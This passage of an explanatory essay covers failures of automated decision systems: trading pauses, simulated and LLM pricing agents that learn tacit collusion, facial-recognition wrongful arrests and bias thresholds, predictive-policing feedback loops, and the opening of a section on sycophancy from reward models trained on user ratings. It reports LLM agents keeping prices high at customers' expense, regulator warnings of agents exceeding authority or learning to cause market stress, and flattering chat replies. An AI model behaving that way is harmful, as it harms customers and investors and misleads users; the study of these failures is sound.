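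In a 2019 study of many trading pauses on the Nasdaq exchange, Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath found that pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders arrive at a new price. However, prices then became more volatile, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. On 24 August 2015, the system paused trading nearly 1,300 times in more than 470 funds and shares. Traders could not easily keep a fund's price in line with the prices of the shares it held when either had stopped trading. Pauses in individual securities can thus break the link that Menkveld and Yueshen think failed in 2010.

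Pre-trade checks block a dangerous order before it reaches the market. An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 requires brokers to have automatic limits that reject mistaken orders and orders that exceed what the customer or the firm can afford. The rule was in force when Knight's servers malfunctioned, but Knight had no adequate limit at the point where it sent orders to the exchanges. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the rule.

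Partial checks limited the damage from a trading error in London in May 2022. A Citigroup trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion of it and passed the other $189 billion to a selling program. The program had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order, largely because it was spreading its sales over the rest of the day, a schedule the 2010 program lacked. Those sales were still enough to push down European share prices briefly. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024, partly because it had no check that would have rejected the whole order.

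### Regulators on newer AI

Regulators now worry about programs that find their own strategies. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that firms relying on similar AI models might all sell at once in a crisis. It also warned that a model might learn that market stress increases its profits and act to make stress more likely. The first danger resembles the 2010 crash, when separate programs amplified one another's trades. The second would be new, because neither the fund company's program nor Knight's servers could discover strategies of their own.

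In December 2025, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents might act beyond their authority, and that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that hurt investors or markets. A month later, a committee of British MPs criticised the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury for taking a wait-and-see approach to AI in finance. The committee called for tests of how firms would cope with a market shock driven by AI.

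These warnings describe what could happen, and none rests on a crash traced to a trading program that learns. That is only mildly reassuring, because the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring financial firms' use of AI. Even in 2010, when the main program followed a single rule and regulators could identify the account behind every E-mini trade, researchers disputed the cause of the crash for years.

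## Pricing and trading programs that learn to collude

Programs that learn from their own profits can fail in a way that makes their owners richer, unlike the selling program in the Flash Crash, which followed a fixed rule and lost its owner money. In simulations, rival learning programs have repeatedly settled on high prices, although nobody told them to cooperate and they could not send each other messages.

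### Why two rivals may keep prices high

Suppose two shops sell similar goods. If both charge a high price, each earns 15 a period. If one undercuts the other, it earns 22 in that period, but the other then cuts its price too, and each earns 10 a period from then on.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how much a shop values later profits, which is measured by the discount factor, δ. A profit of 1 is worth δ today if it arrives next period, δ² if it arrives the period after, and so on.

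keep the price high: 15 + 15δ + 15δ² + … = 15 ÷ (1 − δ)

undercut: 22 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 22 + 10δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Multiplying both values by (1 − δ) shows that keeping the price high is at least as good as undercutting when 15 ≥ 22 − 12δ, or when δ is at least 7/12 (about 0.58). At a discount factor of 0.95, keeping the price high is worth 300 and undercutting is worth 212. At 0.5, the values are 30 and 32, so undercutting is better.

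Economists call this arrangement tacit collusion when sellers reach it without talking. For it to work, sellers must care about later profits and be able to see and respond to a price cut. Researchers can remove either condition in a simulation and see whether prices fall.

### How Q-learning works

Reinforcement learning is training in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher numerical reward. Q-learning is a simple form of it. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in (a state) and a column for each action. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the total discounted profit from taking that action in that state and then choosing the best-looking actions afterwards. After every action, the program updates one cell:

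new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit just earned + δ × highest Q in the next state)

The learning rate, α, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the latest result counts against earlier ones.

Suppose a program runs one of the two shops, with δ at 0.95 and α at 0.15, and both shops charged the high price last period. The program estimates the value of keeping the price high at 300 and the value of undercutting at 320, so it undercuts. It earns 22 and ends up in a price war, where its highest estimate is 200. The new estimate for undercutting is 0.85 × 320 + 0.15 × (22 + 0.95 × 200), or about 304. Undercutting a second time lowers the estimate to 290, which is less than 300, so from then on the program keeps its price high.

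The program has no model of its rival and no concept of a price war. The rival affects the program's calculations only through the profit and the state that follow each action. To correct mistaken estimates, the program must also try actions that look bad, so it sometimes picks at random, though less and less often as it learns.

### Simulated sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learning programs sell competing products. Each program chose from 15 prices, and its state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so its table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The programs started with no knowledge of the market. Each session ran until neither program's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods, and the researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

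They measured the results on a scale from competition to monopoly:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what the sellers earn when neither could do better by changing its price alone, and monopoly profit is what they would earn under a single owner. The profit gain is the share of the gap between these two levels that the sellers captured. It averaged between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of random experimentation.

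High prices could have come from poor learning rather than collusion, so the researchers also examined the programs' strategies. When one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. Removing either condition for tacit collusion brought pricing close to competitive levels. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and rounding to the 15 available prices could account for up to 12 of those 16 points. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a cut, also priced roughly competitively.

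Adding competitors weakened the collusion but did not end it. With four programs, the profit gain was still 56%. When another seller entered and left the market at random, the gain was just under 60%.

### Simulated traders with private information

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) moved the experiment to a financial market. In each period, two Q-learning traders receive private information about an asset's value and choose how much to buy or sell. Noise traders place random orders. Other investors ignore news and buy more whenever the price falls below the asset's long-run average value. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the informed and random orders, but not who placed them. The asset's value then becomes public, and each informed trader earns the difference between value and price on every unit.

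In this market, traders collude by trading less. A large order moves the price towards the asset's true value, which reduces the profit on every unit for both traders. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than its usual price, and each unit the traders buy raises the price by $1.

| Units bought | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 each | $16 | $16 |
| 3 each | $18 | $18 |
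| 4 by the first, 3 by the second | $20 | $15 |

Buying four units each is the competitive result, because neither trader could earn more by changing only its own order. Buying three each would earn them the most together, but only 12.5% more than competing. The model has much the same structure, so its excess profits look modest. When random orders were small, the programs got about three-quarters of the way from competition to a perfect cartel and earned about 10% more than competing traders would.

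The programs came to restrain their trading in two ways. One was the threat of punishment, which worked when random orders were small and many investors ignored the news, because the last price then showed whether someone had traded heavily. After an unusually large price move, both programs traded heavily for about two periods, earned less, and then returned to restrained trading. When the researchers removed the past price from the programs' data, the excess profit disappeared.

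When random orders were large, the price revealed too little for threats to work, but the programs still limited their orders because they all made the same learning error. A large purchase sometimes coincides with a burst of random buying, which pushes the price up and causes a heavy loss. The program then lowers its estimate of the profit from large purchases and rarely tries them again, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky gain causes no lasting error, because the program repeats the action and the estimate settles back to the true average. Large orders produce the biggest swings in profit, so the programs tend to abandon them even when they would be profitable.

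Dou and colleagues distinguished the two routes by forcing one trained program to trade more heavily for a single period. That program gained at the other's expense in both kinds of market. When random orders were small, both programs then traded heavily as punishment, but when random orders were large, the other program carried on as before. The researchers call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

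### Whether to call it collusion

The columnist Aaron Brown (2025) argues in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing. Because the Wharton paper's abstract rules out agreement, communication and intent, Brown thinks the paper doesn't describe collusion.

Brown's use of "collusion" is close to the legal meaning. Antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent, and Dou and colleagues accept that the behaviour they found falls largely outside its reach. Economists often use the word for a pattern of behaviour. Calvano and colleagues require a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes high prices worth keeping, and they exclude high prices that come from a failure to optimise. Programs that punish each other meet that standard. Brown's objection is therefore strongest against the second route, in which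 programs share a learning error and so do not collude even by this definition. Other investors bear the same cost whether or not the behaviour is called collusion.

Hao Yang, who discussed *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* at a workshop, said that policies based on economic theory should remain largely valid because the programs ended up behaving much as that theory predicts. Yang also pointed to a study in which Q-learning market makers did not undercut each other, which suggests that such caution is not limited to the paper's simulated market. But Yang questioned whether trading firms train programs for nearly as long as in the paper's simulations, whether they have enough data to do so, and whether market conditions stay the same from one episode to the next.

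### Slow learners and real markets

At a typical setting, the simulated sellers needed about 850,000 periods on average to settle, which would take eight years if a shop changed its prices every five minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. However, when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The programs then regained most of what they had lost in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

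Financial markets move faster, but Dou and colleagues' programs also needed far more practice, between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period per millisecond, that would take between most of a US trading day and more than eight years of trading days. The model also reveals each asset's true value at the end of every period, while real markets seldom establish that value within a millisecond.

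The results may also depend on the choice of Q-learning. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven other learning algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings ended near the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues' programs kept more than 77% of the possible gain even when customers saw the products as identical, so the type of market probably doesn't explain the difference. Most of the seven algorithms don't estimate how today's price will affect a rival's later prices, so they have little basis for giving up a quick profit.

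Firms use learning programs in real markets. The SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, and hedge funds are adopting AI for trading. Firms seldom disclose how their software works, so most evidence about these markets has to come from prices.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence comes from a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. The researchers had detailed price records but no list of which stations had bought the software, so they inferred this from sudden shifts in how often a station changed its prices, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals.

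Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. For example, a station might adopt it because local demand is rising. The researchers therefore used adoption across each station's brand to predict whether the station itself adopted the software, since a decision at headquarters is less likely to reflect conditions at a single station.

In the 2020 draft, adopting the pricing software raised margins by about 9% on average, but only at stations with local competitors, which counts against the idea that the software simply manages costs or forecasts demand better. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted.

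That delay is consistent with programs taking time to learn, but it doesn't prove that they learned. The researchers could not inspect the software, and station owners may have spent the year adjusting its settings. A fixed rule such as "match any price cut at once" can also keep prices high, because it removes competitors' incentive to cut theirs. The study is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but weaker evidence that the software does so by learning.

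### RealPage and rivals' data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice and several states sued it in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave the company private lease data, which its software used to recommend rents to all of them. In November 2025 the department announced a proposed settlement. RealPage agreed to stop using rivals' current private data to set rents, to train its models only on private data at least 12 months old, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It did not admit wrongdoing and paid no fine.

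Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, sets out the case made by defenders of pricing software before answering it. Some evidence suggests that the software makes rents respond faster to the market, which can mean lower rents in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better forecasts also tempt cartel members to cut prices when they expect high demand.

RealPage's software and the simulated sellers could both raise prices, but they call for different remedies. RealPage depended on landlords who chose to give private data to a company that also served their competitors. A court can find the contracts behind that arrangement and stop the data sharing. The simulated sellers used only each other's prices, which any customer can see. Petrol stations display their prices by the road, so even under a ban on sharing private data, their software would have all the information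 it needs to collude.

### Language models as price-setters

The doubt about slow learning applies much less to large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, because they need no practice in a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of these models in the same kind of market as Calvano and colleagues' programs, for only 300 periods. They told each model in everyday language to maximise its firm's long-term profit, without mentioning cooperation or price wars or revealing that the rival was a computer. The models quickly reached prices well above the competitive level.

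Small changes in the wording of the instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that lowering the price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first brought profits close to those of a monopoly.

The models write out their reasoning before choosing a price, so Fish and colleagues could test whether reasoning about price wars affected the choice. They rewound a session, replaced the model's latest reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another session, and let the model continue. The model then set substantially higher prices. In later versions of the study, the main results held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than the ones they first tested.

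Real competitors are rarely as alike as these pairs. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the openly available model DeepSeek-R1 to test sellers that differed from one another. They made a model patient or short-sighted by telling it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted models | About 0% |
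| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient model and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues connect the weak collusion between language models and Q-learning programs with the finding from Germany that margins rose only where all local competitors adopted the software. They suggest that programs of different types can't interpret each other's signals. If so, a market where most sellers rent the same few language models would be more prone to high prices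 than one with a variety of pricing software.

Bichler and colleagues found that how a firm connects the model to its prices also matters. Models that saw the full price history and set a new price every period kept prices high, even where the cheapest seller takes every customer. Those that saw only a summary, and issued a range of prices with probabilities every 25 periods, moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. In mixed pairs, one model sometimes set a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, which left both prices above cost. The researchers avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because of its legal implications.

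All these experiments took place in simplified markets, and there is little evidence so far from real ones. Delta Air Lines says it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares. Fish and colleagues cite research showing that the share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that profit margins grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Neither finding shows collusion, because successful firms may adopt AI sooner, and better pricing can raise margins without coordination between rivals.

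### Who pays for the high prices

Most of the programs in these studies were set to pursue profit, which is what a shop or trading firm wants, whereas clicks and comments are proxies for something else. An owner who found out that its program had learned to avoid price wars would have no reason of its own to change the objective. The cost falls on customers, so this is an external harm. In the trading simulations in the March 2025 draft by Dou and colleagues, profits from threats came mainly from the investors who ignore news, and profits from shared errors came mainly from the noise traders. Prices also became a worse guide to what assets were worth.

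The shared learning error is a partial exception. Each program misses profitable trades, so an owner who noticed could gain by correcting the error, and the rival program would not retaliate. But if the rival's owner also corrected it, both would earn less than if neither had. For this reason, when the researchers let the programs choose their own learning rates, the programs could settle on cruder learning.

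The language models provide the best evidence that the business objective matters more than the training method. Q-learning programs learn to keep prices high from millions of rounds of profit and loss, but the language models did the same without that practice when simply told to maximise long-term profit. Fish and colleagues also cite a study in which human managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills favoured undercutting and earned less. More capable pricing software may therefore make this failure more common, unless there are many sellers or they differ greatly from one another.

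Regulators can test pricing programs in a way they cannot test human managers. Calvano and colleagues point out that an authority could demand a firm's program and run it in a copy of the firm's market. Bichler and colleagues add that a test of a language model would have to cover how the firm feeds it data and how often prices are set, as well as the model and its instructions. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responds to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. This remedy would be easy to apply, but a profit-seeking firm has little reason to use it unless the law requires it.

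## Facial recognition and crime prediction in policing

Companies can use pricing software to raise profits at their customers' expense. Police forces have no profits to raise, so they judge software by the leads and arrests it produces. A wrong lead wastes some of a detective's time, but it can put the person it names in jail for months.

### How a face search works

An officer starts with a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software turns the face into a string of numbers, compares it with every photograph in a database and gives each pair a similarity score. It then lists the closest matches, best first. The officer can also set a match threshold, the minimum score a photograph needs to appear on the list.

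Without a threshold, meaning a minimum similarity score for a match, the software always returns somebody, so it returns the wrong person when the culprit's photograph isn't in the database. A high threshold can make it miss a photograph that is there. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, measured both errors in the software that searches the UK's Police National Database (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a test database of about 180,000 photographs and 3,914 for people who were not.

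| Match threshold | Searches that returned the right person, when in the database | Searches that returned an innocent person, when the right person was absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false positive and lost about 7% of correct matches. But the test pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, and none came from a security camera.

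False positives also multiply with the size of the database. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people only once in a million comparisons.

expected false matches = photographs searched × error rate per comparison

| Database | Photographs | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of wanted people | 1,800 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| The laboratory's test database | 180,000 | 0.18 | 16% |
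| Police National Database | 19 million | 19 | Almost 100% |

A search of the national database would return about 19 lookalikes, plus the culprit if he is there, so at least 19 in 20 candidates would be innocent. This simple multiplication assumes that every comparison carries a separate chance of a false match. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page from the US standards institute, notes that some search software doesn't work that way. Police can also use a stricter threshold for a larger database, but they would then miss more culprits.

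The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, bought the software for the national database, and police forces run about 25,000 searches a month. Detroit's police have a contract with DataWorks, whose program runs face-matching algorithms from other companies. Taxpayers fund both. The buyers count possible matches and arrests, and neither number falls when a match is wrong. A false match harms someone whose photograph is in the database, which in the UK means someone police once detained, and in Michigan can be anyone with a driving licence.

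### Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. The footage was dark, and he never looked straight at the camera. The police arrested Robert Williams. The *First Amended Complaint* (2023) describes what they did, but it is one side's account because it comes from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group that represented Williams.

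In March 2019 the Michigan State Police searched for a match to a blurry still from the footage. The software returned Williams's expired licence photograph but did not rate his current one a likely match. In their report, the state police warned in capital letters that the result was only an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest. They left out the similarity score and the other candidates, and Detroit's police didn't ask for them.

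A salesperson had spoken to the thief in person, but the shop didn't want its staff to appear in court, so the detective showed six photographs to a security consultant who had only watched the footage. Another detective had already told her about the face match, and she picked Williams while comparing the photographs with a still of the thief. When the detective requested a warrant, he did not mention that she had never seen the thief in person. He also had not checked where Williams was at the time of the theft. Williams was driving home from work outside the city.

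Police arrested Williams outside his home on 9 January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. By then Detroit had banned face searches for non-violent thefts but had not applied the ban to searches already made. James Craig, then the police chief, called the investigation "clearly sloppy". He estimated that the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it alone.

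Williams sued in 2021, and Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000, as Fortune (2024) reported. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) lists the new rules. Police may not hold a line-up based only on a face match, or seek a warrant based only on a match and a line-up. They may not tell witnesses that software picked out a suspect. Detroit must also audit every case since 2017 in which it used a face search to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

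The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes Williams's arrest as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest based on a false face match. Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, list 14 cases known by April 2026, including earlier arrests in New Jersey in February 2019 and in Detroit that July.

The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the US total of wrongful arrests involving face recognition at 15 in June. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine as of March. Neither count gives an error rate, because neither includes the number of searches. The total may have risen since June. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio, who is not on the April list,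 sue the detective in his case. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI match.

### Why checking by eye often fails

Better checking would have kept Williams out of jail whatever the software returned, but carelessness is only part of the explanation. A face search picks the people in a large database who look most like the culprit, so a witness or officer who then compares the faces is largely repeating the same test. In the example above, an officer who could reject nine in ten lookalikes would still be left with about two innocent people.

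Yu and Wessler found that line-ups containing someone picked by a face search contributed to at least seven of the wrongful arrests. In other cases, the only confirmation was an officer's own comparison of two photographs. Other evidence could have cleared many of these people. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the footage was not pregnant. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man New York police were looking for. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, although she lived in Oklahoma and her social media posts placed her there at the time.

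Written warnings have not been enough. The report on Robert Williams included one, and ID Tech notes that Osorio's complaint cites a similar rule at the Kentucky police department. Detroit's settlement goes further by requiring independent evidence and two supervisors' approval before a detective seeks a warrant.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid made similar mistakes when it used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. Its staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Shops and police forces have different goals, so this failure probably has more to do with the task of searching for a few people among many than with how the buyer defines success.

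### Error rates by sex, age and ethnicity

In 2019 NIST found that most face recognition algorithms were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. In a passage that the ACLU quotes in its complaint, NIST reported that false positive rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. The rates varied by a factor of 100 between countries. NIST used good photographs, so poor lighting can't explain the gap.

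The results depended heavily on the algorithm. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* points out that NIST could detect no demographic difference in false positives for six suppliers of search algorithms. The association represents companies that sell the technology, but its point undermines any claim that face recognition must be biased. That doesn't help people in a city that bought a worse product. The ACLU's complaint says that both algorithms tested from Rank One, one of two suppliers that DataWorks recommends, misidentified Black people far more often than White people.

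NIST's 2022 follow-up found that bias had decreased but that it was hard to measure by how much, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. NIST last updated its table of demographic differences in March 2025. For each algorithm, NIST sets a threshold that gives three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then compares the groups with the most and fewest errors. Each comparison is between two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the top-ranked algorithms now show very small demographic differences.

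According to NIST, false positive rates differ between groups when an algorithm gives one group systematically higher similarity scores, which can happen if its training included too few pictures of that group. The same threshold is then more lenient for that group than for others. Missed matches depend more on the photograph, such as when the camera underexposes dark skin.

The British test found both kinds of difference.

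| Group | Innocent person returned, at a threshold of 0.80 | Right person returned, at a threshold of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |

The 9.9% figure comes from only 60 Black women, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 15%. Even 5% would be far above the rate for White women. At 0.90, nobody was falsely matched, but the software missed 17% of the Black men it should have found. The laboratory also calculated that the mix of people police search for can affect who appears on candidate lists more than the algorithm's bias does.

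### The British threshold dispute

In December 2025, an investigation for the Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported that British police chiefs had learned in September 2024 that their facial recognition technology was biased. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads (Wilding and Boffey, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*).

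The council's own documents support this account. They show that the share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. The documents state that the change reduced bias but describe its effect on police work as significantly negative.

How much the stricter setting harmed investigations depends on how many of the lost leads were correct, which a count of leads doesn't show. In the laboratory's test, raising the setting from 0.80 to 0.90 lost few correct matches, which would suggest that most of the lost leads were false. But true matches score lower when the picture is poor, so the stricter setting may have missed many culprits in real cases.

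The authorities would not tell the reporters which threshold police now use, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that at the police setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where Black women were far more likely than White women to be falsely matched.

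The police have a reasonable argument for a low threshold. A trained operator and then an investigator review every possible match, so a false lead may take up only a few minutes, while a missed one could leave a rapist free. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but it is unclear how many innocent people they had questioned. The forces that objected to the stricter setting would have had to deal with the missed suspects, whereas false matches mostly harm people outside the police.

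Police chiefs knew about the bias and reduced it with a stricter setting, then reversed the change because it produced fewer leads. The extra false matches are therefore mainly an external harm. The objective was probably misspecified too, since false leads waste officers' time, and a force that counted only correct leads might have kept the stricter setting.

The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed nobody had told it about the bias earlier. The Home Office has asked the police inspectorate to investigate and has bought a new algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant demographic differences. Upgrading the old one might also have helped. Its maker, Cognitec, told Biometric Update that police were running version 5.5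 when 5.9 was available, and that later versions were more accurate and much less biased.

### Setting the cost of errors before or after training

A threshold reflects a judgment about which errors matter most. Developers often build that judgment into training instead, by penalising a model more heavily for those errors. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice on two tasks unrelated to policing: detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays and classifying pictures from CIFAR, a standard set of test images.

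For the X-rays, the researchers treated a missed case of pneumonia as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They trained one version of the model with that weighting and another without it, then applied the weighting to the second version's predictions. In the simplest form of this adjustment, a doctor would investigate any patient with more than a 1% estimated chance of pneumonia. The version adjusted afterwards had lower weighted error in every run and at every stage of training. Adjusting afterwards also worked better for the CIFAR pictures.

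Autor and colleagues explain that a model has to learn to tell cases apart as well as decide how to label them. Heavy penalties for missing pneumonia push all its risk estimates upwards. Once it gives nearly every doubtful case a high estimate, learning to distinguish a 20% risk from a 60% risk does little to reduce its penalties.

The lesson applies only partly to face searches. Police already make an adjustment after training, because the vendor trains the software to tell faces apart and the police later choose a threshold, the minimum similarity score for a match. The study gives some support to that arrangement, although it did not test face recognition. It does not address how heavily to weigh each type of error, which was the real disagreement in Britain. Its method also adjusts estimated probabilities, whereas face searches produce similarity scores, and the same score can mean different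 things for different groups. One threshold therefore can't give every group the same error rates, and vendors still have to reduce the differences between groups during training.

### What police gain

Facial recognition does find people. In the British test, with no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. A 2021 upgrade returned seven times as many correct matches as the previous version in Home Office tests. Police also use the searches to identify missing and dead people.

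London's Metropolitan Police credit facial recognition with 1,300 arrests, Quinn reports in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. This is evidence that police use the results, but some of those people might have been caught anyway, and some may not have been convicted. Estimating the benefit fairly would require comparing similar cases with and without a face search.

Live cameras have a better record on false positives. They compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, which is usually far shorter than a national database. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the Metropolitan Police scanned 3.1 million faces and had ten false alerts, four of which officers dismissed before approaching anyone. Eight of the ten people were Black or from another ethnic minority, though ten cases are too few to measure bias reliably. A false alert can still be serious.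 Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime, says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

### Feedback in crime prediction

Crime-prediction software recommends where to patrol, usually based on recorded crime. If police want to know where crime happens, using recorded crime is a wrong-concept error, because they record more crime in the places they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) models the problem as an urn of coloured balls.

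Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in one district, and each blue ball for a recorded crime in another. Every day, police draw a ball at random and patrol the matching district. If they discover a crime there, they return the ball and add another of the same colour. Otherwise, they return just the ball they drew.

Suppose the two districts have equal crime, but the urn starts with two red balls and one blue. For simplicity, suppose also that every patrol discovers one crime. After one patrol, there is a two-thirds chance that three of the four balls are red, and a one-third chance that two are.

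expected red share after one day = (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 2/4) = 2/3

The same result holds on every later day, so the red district's expected share remains two-thirds however long the police collect data. In any single run, the share drifts before settling. With three balls at the start, the red district ends up with less than half the patrols in about a quarter of runs. With 200 red and 100 blue, its share nearly always settles between 61% and 72%, so collecting more data does little to offset a long history of uneven records.

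The outcome is worse if crime rates differ. If the red district has 10% more crime than the other district, its fair share of patrols would be about 52%. In the urn model, its share instead approaches 100%, because discovering more crime there brings more patrols, which then discover more crime.

Ensign and Friedler show that police can stop the loop by changing the data they feed into the software, for example by giving less weight to crimes discovered where patrols are more frequent. If the red district gets twice as many patrols as the blue, police would count one-third of the crimes they discover there and two-thirds of those they discover in the blue district. Both districts would then gain records at the same average rate, and their shares would move towards equality. Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, but they can't remove it entirely without such a correction.

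In a 2016 study, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software, on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. They also used a national health survey to estimate where people used drugs. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the algorithm mostly flagged poorer districts with large minority populations. Policing based on its predictions would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents. When the researchers assumed that patrols raised recorded crime by 20% wherever they went, the algorithm predicted even more crime in the same places.

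This was a simulation. PredPol objected that its customers did not use the software to predict drug crimes. The software relied on reports of offences such as burglary and car theft, which usually come from victims. Using these reports should weaken the feedback, as Ensign and Friedler's model predicts.

Evidence from real patrols is mixed. PredPol's founders and their colleagues ran a trial in Los Angeles that randomly assigned each day's patrols to follow either the software's map or one drawn by police analysts. They reported that the software's patrols reduced crime by about 7%, and that the racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two sets of patrols. But both maps relied on police records, so the trial could not reveal a bias they shared.

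The news site The Markup checked 23,631 of the software's 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Plainfield police said they had hardly used the software. A feedback loop can't form if officers ignore the predictions, so Plainfield is evidence of poor accuracy but not of runaway feedback.

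## Chat assistants trained on user approval

Pricing software and face searches can harm people who never chose to use them. The people who rate a chat assistant are usually the people it is supposed to help, so their ratings often protect them. But people also give high ratings to replies that flatter them, which can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because of sycophancy.

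### How ratings become a reward

No formula defines a good reply, so developers ask people which of two replies is better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set out the standard method in 2022. The reward model gives every reply a score, and the gap between two scores corresponds to a probability:

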